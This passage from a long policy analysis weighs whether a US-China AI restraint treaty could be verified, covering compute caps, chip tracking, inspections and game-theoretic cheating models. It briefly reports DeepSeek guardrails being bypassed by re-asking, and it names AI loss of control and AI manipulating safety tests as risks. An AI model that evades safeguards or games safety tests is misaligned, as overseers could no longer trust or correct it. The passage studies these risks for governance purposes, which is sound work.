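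But if Beijing's main aim were to slow the United States, it might have welcomed the American executives' call for pacing in September. Instead, it dismissed the call. Beijing may have had other objections, since Amodei also wanted to tighten chip controls. The agent policy is harder for the sceptic to explain, because it puts duties on Chinese developers and does nothing to slow American ones.

Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her reading fits the evidence better. If she is right, China would agree to test its models and report accidents much more readily than to stop building larger ones.

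### Restrictions on China's own models

Beijing has lately been considering whether to restrict *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Restrictions would hurt Chinese companies, which have released many of their best models this way. Releasing them openly wins the companies goodwill, investors and talent, and it may bring business to Chinese cloud services, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

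Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicts that China will impose restrictions on its models once they become good enough at hacking, because criminals could use a freely available model to attack Chinese networks too. China's commerce ministry has led closed-door talks since June on limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. By late October, China had new AI export controls, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says they are "not the end of open weight".

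These export controls are ambiguous evidence of concern about safety. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, written while the controls were still under discussion, argues that Beijing had realised the world's reliance on Chinese models gives it leverage, and that it wants to control that leverage. Whatever the motive, an export control limits who can use a model outside China. The company can still train and use the model at home, so China could impose strict export controls and keep racing to develop AI.

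Some Chinese companies have voluntarily begun to place modest limits on how their models are released and used. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot has curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. Such safeguards can be weak. Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's guardrails on hacking just by asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*.

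Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. But given how Beijing handled COVID-19, she expects it would withhold information about the incident, which would defeat the purpose of the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September.

Self-improving AI would be a harder test of Beijing's concern about safety. Framework 3.0 warns about it, but Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with Anthropic in this field. No binding rule has yet made them delay this work while they are behind. Such a rule would be the strongest sign yet that Beijing would give up capability for safety.

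## Whether a hidden Chinese AI project would be detected under a draft treaty

No Chinese rule limits how powerful a model a company may train, so a restraint agreement would have to set a limit and provide a way to check compliance. The United States' chance of noticing a Chinese violation would depend mostly on the size of the secret project. American intelligence could probably find a project that used tens of thousands of chips in one place, but could easily miss one that used a few hundred. A few hundred chips would be enough to break the cap in a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute that campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI.

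### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades, and they admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

The limits on training depend on how many operations a run takes:

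- A run above 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ operations.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first review the code and data. It may use only methods on an approved list.
- Anyone may do a smaller run without asking.

This cap is very strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as it allows, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

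The draft measures chips in *H100-equivalents*, after Nvidia's H100. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

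The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue.

A new technical body would collect the declarations and inspection results and pass all of them to Washington and Beijing. Each government would also use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance. Both would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means, or to deliberately hide things from them.

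### How many chips a secret run would need

On paper, an H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. The figure for the coarser 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the 16-bit figure. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so in a year one chip does

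4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²² operations.

A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 790 chip-years, which is equivalent to 790 chips running for a year or about 10,000 running for a month.

Scher and colleagues say an H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. As a rough check, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, which works out to about 670 watts per H100-equivalent. The table uses 700 watts and excludes cooling and other equipment.

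| Size of run (operations) | Chips for a year-long run | Their power use | Chips for a month-long run | Their power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the draft's cap) | 79 | 0.06 MW | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.6 MW | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 28 MW | 480,000 | 340 MW |

China probably had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by an Epoch AI estimate of how many it had smuggled in. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 2% of them if it lasted a year, or about a quarter if it lasted a month. A month-long run at the draft treaty's cap would need one chip in 2,000.

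Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They call 1,000 "unclear" and say that the search may become quite difficult below 100. So China could break their cap within a month using a cluster that they aren't sure anyone would find. They also assume that chips work about 2.5 times as fast as in the table, which would shorten that month to 12 days.

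The limit on further training is weaker still. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to register, would pass 10²³ operations in about six months.

But China could break the cap without gaining an advantage. Both countries keep their existing models, so China would gain little from secretly training a worse one. To overtake the best American models, it would probably need a training run hundreds of times larger than the cap. A low cap therefore gives the United States a margin for error, because it can miss small violations as long as it catches a project before it reaches that size.

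Relying on that whole margin would be unwise. DeepSeek-R1 impressed the world with a training run of about 320 chip-years, and a secret project could start from a strong existing model. But researchers usually test their ideas in many smaller runs before the main one, so a real project would need more chips than the final run alone.

Negotiators could instead ban only what they could police. The 1963 test ban did this by leaving out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks. A cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to check than one of 10²⁴, but it would leave less room for error.

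### Chip production and sales records

Two studies of how to verify an AI agreement assume that the cheater would be a capable government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for "well-resourced state actors". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work against states determined to hide violations. The second study considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its fairly hopeful conclusions don't extend to the smallest runs that the draft treaty would ban.

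Scher and Thiergart would look for chips before looking for secret data centres. Several small sites can increasingly work together on one training run, which makes any single building less conspicuous. The chips come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States and its allies could therefore check much of the supply without entering China.

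Outsiders can already learn a lot from chip sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it is running. China's chip industry is also growing, so this method would miss more and more chips unless monitors could work inside Chinese factories, which no current agreement gives them the right to do.

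#### Smuggled chips

Inspectors would want to compare the number of chips sold to China with the number that China declares, but smuggling would make this comparison unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 30 year-long training runs the size of Grok 4's.

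Other ways of counting are no more exact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from how much AI people in China use. The estimate depends on what share of the country's chips is running at a given moment, which the article puts at between 10 and 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than 18 times as many as a month-long run of 10²⁵ operations would need. No official count is public, though ChinaTalk hopes the US government has a credible secret estimate.

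Smuggling leaves traces in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it isn't proof, and the analysis wasn't published until September 2026. Trade figures may show afterwards that many chips went missing, but not which building they ended up in.

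Many of the smuggled chips hidden from the United States are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese officials could find and register them if they wanted to. An agreement might need an amnesty so that China could declare these chips without risking punishment for how it got them. Without other evidence, the United States would still have to trust that China had declared them all.

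### Declared data centres, power use and satellite images

The register would give inspectors a list of sites to visit, where they could count the chips, install cameras and check later that nothing had left. Scher and Thiergart say that these inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology, only permission to enter. As with chemical plants, a visit to a declared site can't reveal an undeclared one. But if the United States could show that a single cluster was missing from the register, that would prove a violation, whatever the owner was using the cluster for.

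Satellites can search for missing sites without China's consent. A large AI data centre gives off a lot of heat and needs cooling equipment, electrical substations and often new transmission lines. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues consider such images very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but less useful for clusters of 1,000.

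The satellites already exist, but identifying what is in their images is harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI used images, permits and company documents to find the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though nobody was trying to hide most of those sites. Intelligence agencies have better images and intercepted signals, so they have probably found more.

Power use narrows the search only when a project is large. A month-long run of 10²⁵ operations would draw 7 megawatts for the chips and perhaps 10 with cooling and other equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, counting only those labelled as data centres. A secret data centre could also be disguised as a factory. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to sites with heavy power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody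 had converted them into data centres. A run at the draft's cap would need no more power than an ordinary commercial building, and there are far too many of those to inspect.

A month-long training run could begin and end between two updates of the register. The United States would have a better chance of noticing the preparations, because a project has to obtain thousands of chips, fit out a building and hire staff before it can start training.

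### Inspections of suspected sites

If analysts suspect that a building houses a secret project, inspectors have to go inside to confirm it. The draft treaty allows this through challenge inspections, which it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government needs credible evidence to request one, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it. A company could delete its files in that time but probably couldn't remove thousands of chips unseen. Inspectors could therefore establish that a secret cluster existed, even if they couldn't tell what it had trained.

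The approval rule is the draft's most obvious weakness. The governing council must agree unanimously to each challenge inspection, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so China could veto a search of its own site. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign of guilt. The draft also allows members to respond to credible evidence of a banned project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. But after a veto, an American president would have to act on suspicion alone, and the *Yinhe* search showed that such suspicion can be wrong.

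The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Inspecting a hundred suspicious buildings would take five years, so inspectors would need good leads. The draft suggests giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, including military sites. That may be the only way to get either military to accept the treaty, but those sites are where a government would most naturally put a secret project.

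No inspector has any of these rights today, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has long done similar work and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites around the world.

### Checks on the chips themselves

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing, or China could carry out a banned run in a registered data centre. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods for checking this.

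One method uses security features inside the chip, which could keep a protected record of its work. This would reveal the most, but a government might not trust a chip that its rival designed, and many existing chips may not be secure enough. A second method attaches devices to the cables between chips and compares the data passing through them with what the operator has declared. A third uses sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors then repeat part of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time.

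Scher and Thiergart call this last idea "compute accounting". If a data centre has 10,000 chips and can account for nearly all their hours, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. They also like a simpler method, which is to limit communication between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in smaller groups. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly internally but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run.

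Limits on connections could probably be ready fairly soon, because they need only small changes to existing equipment. Most other methods aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, but say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, the draft would require switching off any chips that inspectors can't check. That would work, but would be expensive for companies with millions of users.

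These methods also apply only to chips that inspectors know about. They would push a country that wanted to cheat from its declared data centres to a secret one, where it would have fewer chips and would also have to hide the building.

### Informants and intelligence

A large secret project needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. The draft treaty would require governments to protect informants and offer them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials could also interview AI researchers and look for people who had disappeared from their usual jobs. Baker and colleagues think these methods could start with little preparation, but say nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Even with the treaty's protections, a Chinese engineer who reported a state project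 would be taking an enormous risk.

The draft leaves most of the search for secret projects to national intelligence agencies, and the United States would rely partly on spies. Sean Durns therefore has a point when he writes in the Washington Examiner that US intelligence has lost sources in China. But he gives no details and doesn't discuss whether the network has recovered, which outsiders can't know.

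The damage would be greatest in the search for small projects. Satellites and foreign sales records work without agents in China, so the United States might still notice a 28-megawatt site or a large diversion of chips. But it would have to rely almost entirely on informants and intercepted messages to find a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Agents can also report what a government intends, which satellites can't detect.

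In response to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI argues that the methods together make large covert projects hard to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that someone could keep even a project spread over many sites secret. Combining methods does help. For example, if four methods worked independently and each had a 40% chance of exposing a project within a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

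These methods wouldn't be fully independent, though. A government that took care to disguise a building would probably also choose loyal staff and buy its chips discreetly, so the methods would tend to fail together. MIRI's confidence seems justified for a project with tens of thousands of chips, but too high for one near the cap it proposes. Sacks's claim that America "can't verify" is too pessimistic, since a large project would have a lot to hide.

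### How better software shrinks the project

Software progress may be the most serious objection to any cap on computation, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 40,000 chips a year to train would take about 13,000 next year and fewer than 1,500 in the third year. In less than six years, training it would fit under the draft's cap.

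Progress can also come in jumps. One invention, the *transformer* (the design behind today's language models), cut the required computation to about a seventh, according to the same estimate.

For this reason, the draft bans research into better training methods. A ban would probably slow progress considerably, because past progress relied on thousands of researchers who shared much of their work and tested it on large numbers of chips. A small number of people may matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a giant budget. Governments could keep track of a group that size.

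But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check on a research ban, but it ranks them by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, so work on verifying such bans is at an early stage.

A restraint agreement would therefore get harder to police every year that research continued. The cap would have to fall over time, or the inspectors would have to get better at finding small clusters. This also favors negotiating soon, while a dangerous project would still need a large building.

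### Whether inspectors can count AI's inputs

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They say countries compete in AI over computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity, and write that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". But the export controls they favour depend on tracking some of these inputs.

The claim is right about some inputs and wrong about others. Model weights are files that anyone can copy, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Talent is hard to measure, although governments can follow the careers of well-known researchers. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and powering a large data centre takes equipment that satellites can see. Computing time is harder to check than chips or electricity, but a project's chips limit how much it can have.

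Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls don't have to stop every chip to be useful. Each chip they stop slows China a little, while a single secret cluster could make a treaty fail. Officials can also enforce export controls at factories and ports outside China, but treaty inspectors have to work inside it.

This is a good argument against a cap of 10²⁴ operations, because a thousand smuggled chips could break it in a month. It is much weaker against a cap near the size of today's largest runs. A treaty with the higher cap could also tolerate some smuggling, because a cheat would have to gather tens of thousands of chips to gain much. Inspectors would have powers that export officials lack, including the right to enter Chinese data centres and compare the chips there with the sales records. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over the supply chain has a half-life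 of five to ten years. As China learns to make its own advanced chips, foreign sales records will cover less of its stock and export controls will become much less effective.

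## When cheating would pay and when shared danger favours compliance

American intelligence would probably find a large secret AI project in China but could miss a small one. Whether Beijing would start a secret project depends on what it could gain, how long that would take and whether success would make China safer.

### Two ways to score the choice

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. Each country scores 3 if both restrain themselves, 1 if both race, and 0 if it restrains itself while the other races. The outcome then depends on the score for racing alone.

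If racing alone scores 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and score 1, although both would prefer to comply and score 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and people who say China is bound to cheat usually have something like it in mind.

If racing alone scores 2, China does best by matching what the United States does, whether that is restraint or racing. This is an *assurance game*, in which China's choice depends on how likely it thinks the United States is to comply. If that probability is *q*, restraint scores 3*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is therefore better when *q* is above one half.

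The more a country gains by racing alone, the more confident it must be that the other will show restraint to choose restraint itself. If racing alone scores 2.5, that confidence, *q*, has to exceed two thirds. If it scores 4, the expected score is 1 + 3*q* for racing and 3*q* for restraint, so racing is better however much the country trusts the other.

Nobody can observe these scores, but some facts about AI would raise or lower them. Racing alone is worth more if a short lead brings lasting military dominance, and less if it brings only a few months of better products. Racing alone is worth much less if the winner might lose control of what it builds. Its value also depends on how long the cheat would be racing alone, since the other country can start again once it finds out.

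### How long the American lead would last

Suppose the United States has a lead of *L* months and stops advancing, while a hidden Chinese project advances at a fraction *f* of the normal pace. The project closes *f* months of the gap every month, so the lead lasts *L*/*f* months. An eight-month lead would last 32 months if the project ran at a quarter of the normal pace, and eight months if it ran at full pace.

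If China cheated in secret, its AI would probably advance more slowly than before the agreement. A hidden project would have fewer chips and people than the whole Chinese AI sector, and no new American models to learn from. Keeping up the earlier pace would require the whole sector to continue advancing while everyone pretended it had stopped.

We can roughly estimate *f* using a figure from the think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself give it a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to a lead, a project with a tenth of China's chips would run about 11 months behind the country's whole industry. It would then need about 19 months to close an eight-month gap, so *f* would be about 0.4. This assumes the project's stock of chips keeps growing at the usual rate,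 which would be hard to arrange in secret.

If the United States detects the project after *D* months and needs another *R* months to return to full speed, its remaining lead is *L* − *f* × (*D* + *R*). The table assumes an initial lead of eight months, and negative values mean that China is ahead.

| Pace of the hidden project (*f*) | How long the lead lasts | Lead left if the US is back at full speed after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
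|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 months | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 8 months | 2 | −4 | −16 |
| 2 | 4 months | −4 | −16 | −40 |

The last row is for a project in which AI does most of the research and speeds it up. That is the worst case for an agreement, because even a short delay in detection would be too long. The United States could miss a slow project for well over a year and still be ahead. But if detection took about 64 months, as it did for the banned ozone-destroying gas, even a quarter-speed project would put China eight months ahead.

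The starting lead matters less than the pace. At *f* = 0.25, a six-month lead lasts 24 months and a ten-month lead lasts 40. The lead would also last longer if an agreement slowed American companies without stopping them. If they advanced openly at a tenth of the normal pace, a quarter-speed project would need 53 months to close an eight-month gap.

A country that cheated for two and a half years to catch up with its rival would have taken a large risk without gaining a lead, since its model would only be about as good as one the rival already had.

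### Quick resumption

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines when a country would want to cheat on an agreement that relies on a security processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block uses that broke the agreed rules.

They value continued cooperation at 1 and winning the race at *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the country that cheats first goes on to win, cheating pays when

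*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A country would then need a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They set the risk higher because they think an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind, which might include cooperation.

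*p* stays lower if the other side notices the cheating within weeks and starts again at once. Two evenly matched countries then return to a roughly even race, and the cheat has given up the agreement's safety for very little gain. But a long head start could push *p* above 74%.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only report violations might make an agreement more stable than chips that prevent them. If China secretly bypassed the restrictions on its chips, American chips would still be restricted, and unlocking them could take time. With chips that only report violations, the United States could resume the prohibited work immediately. But if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have huge stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and very dangerous race.

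The 74% threshold is sensitive to the values assumed for each outcome. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, it falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI, though they admit that most governments would disagree. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 and winning is still worth 1.5, the threshold falls from 74% to 68%.

At the other extreme, the formula implies that cheating is never worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W*, the value of winning, is 1.5. (The paper prints this cutoff as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Even with the corrected cutoff, the claim is too strong, because a country sure of winning could slow down and make its project safer.

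In this model, the leader is the most tempted to race because it has the best chance of winning, so American cheating is a concern as well as Chinese cheating. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. If the risk is 20%, racing is worth 0.96 and the United States should sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

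### Dangers that both countries share

The size of *d* depends on how far the two countries share the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a government could lose control of its own AI project. Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, designing the next generation of AI without people. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think loss of control would be "highly likely and the default" if people ran such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

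This danger discourages cheating because the cheater would be among the victims. It would probably be worse in a secret project, which could not ask outside experts to check its safeguards. But it deters only projects that get near the dangerous level. A Chinese company that went somewhat over a training cap to build a better coding model might gain something while running little risk of this kind.

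A second shared danger is that terrorists or criminals might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing a model with such abilities may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower's spies, because a published model can't be recalled. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium. They think Washington and Beijing each have an interest in knowing where the other's chips are, just as self-interest led the United States to help Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

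This interest gives Beijing a reason to guard its models and track its chips, but much less reason to refrain from training a powerful model in a locked military facility.

The Communist Party's interest in control may matter more. Beijing held back its own chatbots for months in 2023 while it worked out how to police what they said. A party that cares so much about obedience should dislike an AI that nobody can control. It also has to worry about who inside China would command a controllable one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligent system would give the few people who controlled it enough power to make a coup far more likely. They are writing about American democracy, but Chinese leaders have at least as much reason to fear a general or a company head in that position.

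The same interest could also push the party towards AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and some Chinese officials may find that attractive. An early test could come when a Chinese company matches Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led the White House to vet frontier models before release. ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would license such a model, tightly restrict it or leave it alone.

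### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's success could also restrain both countries, because a country that saw its rival heading for dominance would disable the rival's project before it was finished. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state trying to stop a rival's AI project could begin by spying, then bribe insiders or use hackers to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Defence would be difficult because burying a large data centre might take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and insiders could still sabotage it.

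If this is right, a country caught cheating might lose its whole project as well as its reputation, which would make cheating less attractive even under a weak treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium. They say militaries want the abilities it would ban, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. But they think mutual sabotage would give both countries a reason to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centre is harmless is less likely to have it attacked.

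Sabotage, like a treaty, depends on detection, because nobody can attack a project they haven't found. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability conditional on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, and a mistaken accusation, like the one American officials confidently made about the *Yinhe*'s cargo, could start a war.

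### Why the race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is too dangerous to run, even on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid that only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't notice the project, or expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. A project that large would be hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the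 problem worse, because if China can steal the American work, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

A winner would still have to control a system stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very rapid progress could give one country a decisive advantage, and that such progress would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. They take no position on how likely control is to fail.

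They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They score mutual restraint 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being cheated 0. (Their table swaps the scores for racing alone and being cheated, but the text makes the order clear.) With those scores, restraint is better once the chance that the other side complies exceeds one in nine, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

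The 10 is an illustration, though, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If AI improves gradually and other countries keep up, no country gains a decisive advantage, and the fear of attack mostly disappears. Cheating would then bring modest benefits at modest risk, which may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma with low stakes. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspections could expose military secrets. They hope for a narrow agreement on the largest frontier projects.

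### Why Beijing might take the risk anyway

Shared danger restrains only leaders who believe in it, and Chinese policymakers generally seem to think they can manage the risk. A leader who puts the risk at 1% has much less reason to comply than one who puts it at 30%. Each government also has to judge what the other believes.

Even leaders who believe AI could escape human control may accept that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere to be below three in a million.

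Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a cautious government could decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Racing is then the safer choice. An agreement would reverse the decision if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

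A country that is behind may have a further reason to gamble, since an agreement could freeze it in second place. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if China values that position at 0.6 instead of 1, it needs only a 44% chance of winning to justify cheating, compared with 74% for an equal partner. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China would see a slowdown as a ceiling imposed just as its advantages were becoming clearer. China is adding power stations much faster than the United States, for example.

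But being behind also lowers China's chance of winning, perhaps to well under 44%. Whether a trailing country is more tempted to cheat depends on which effect is larger. The terms of the deal matter too, because a limit that let China catch up to a shared ceiling would be worth more to Beijing than a freeze.

### Ways to change Beijing's incentives

McGuire thinks that his "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to welcome limits on it. A quarter-speed project would need six to eight years to close that gap, on the simple calculation above.

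The chip rule of November 2026 moved some way in this direction. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, besides capping rentals, the rule requires licences for chips going to Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, and closes loopholes that let Chinese companies get foreign manufacturers such as TSMC to make chips for them. McGuire called it good but imperfect. One worry is that Chinese companies will rent chips inside the United States instead.

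A wider lead would protect the United States against cheating, but it might make a deal harder to reach. A freeze would then leave China further behind than it is now, and an American government with a two-year lead might see no reason to limit itself. McGuire's plan therefore depends on Washington being willing to trade away an advantage it had just worked hard to gain.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. China's record gives some support for using such threats, since the threat of sanctions before Xi's 2015 visit helped produce the hacking pledge.

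But China can now hit back harder. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Trump backed down in last year's trade war after effective Chinese retaliation. Mukherjee writes in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage* that the United States controls advanced chip design while China dominates the processing of critical minerals. Each could do the other enormous economic damage but would expect a devastating response. According to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), even the chip rule took months, partly because Trump was courting Xi. Beijing might reasonably doubt that he would carry out a much larger threat.

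Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a less ambitious proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs that AI was becoming dangerous faster than safeguards could keep up. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When the signs appeared, certain kinds of development would have to slow or stop. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

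This avoids an argument over how fast AI should advance in general and requires no sacrifice until there is evidence of danger. But most of the signs appear inside companies, where a rival government can't see them. American companies would also probably reach the warning signs first, because they are ahead. Beijing might like a rule that usually stopped the Americans first, but Washington would want it to bind Chinese companies at the same time.

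Wagman's plan seems the easiest to start with because neither country has to give up its position before talks begin. Chip controls could still support the plan if Washington made clear which controls it would relax in return for compliance.

### The view from Beijing

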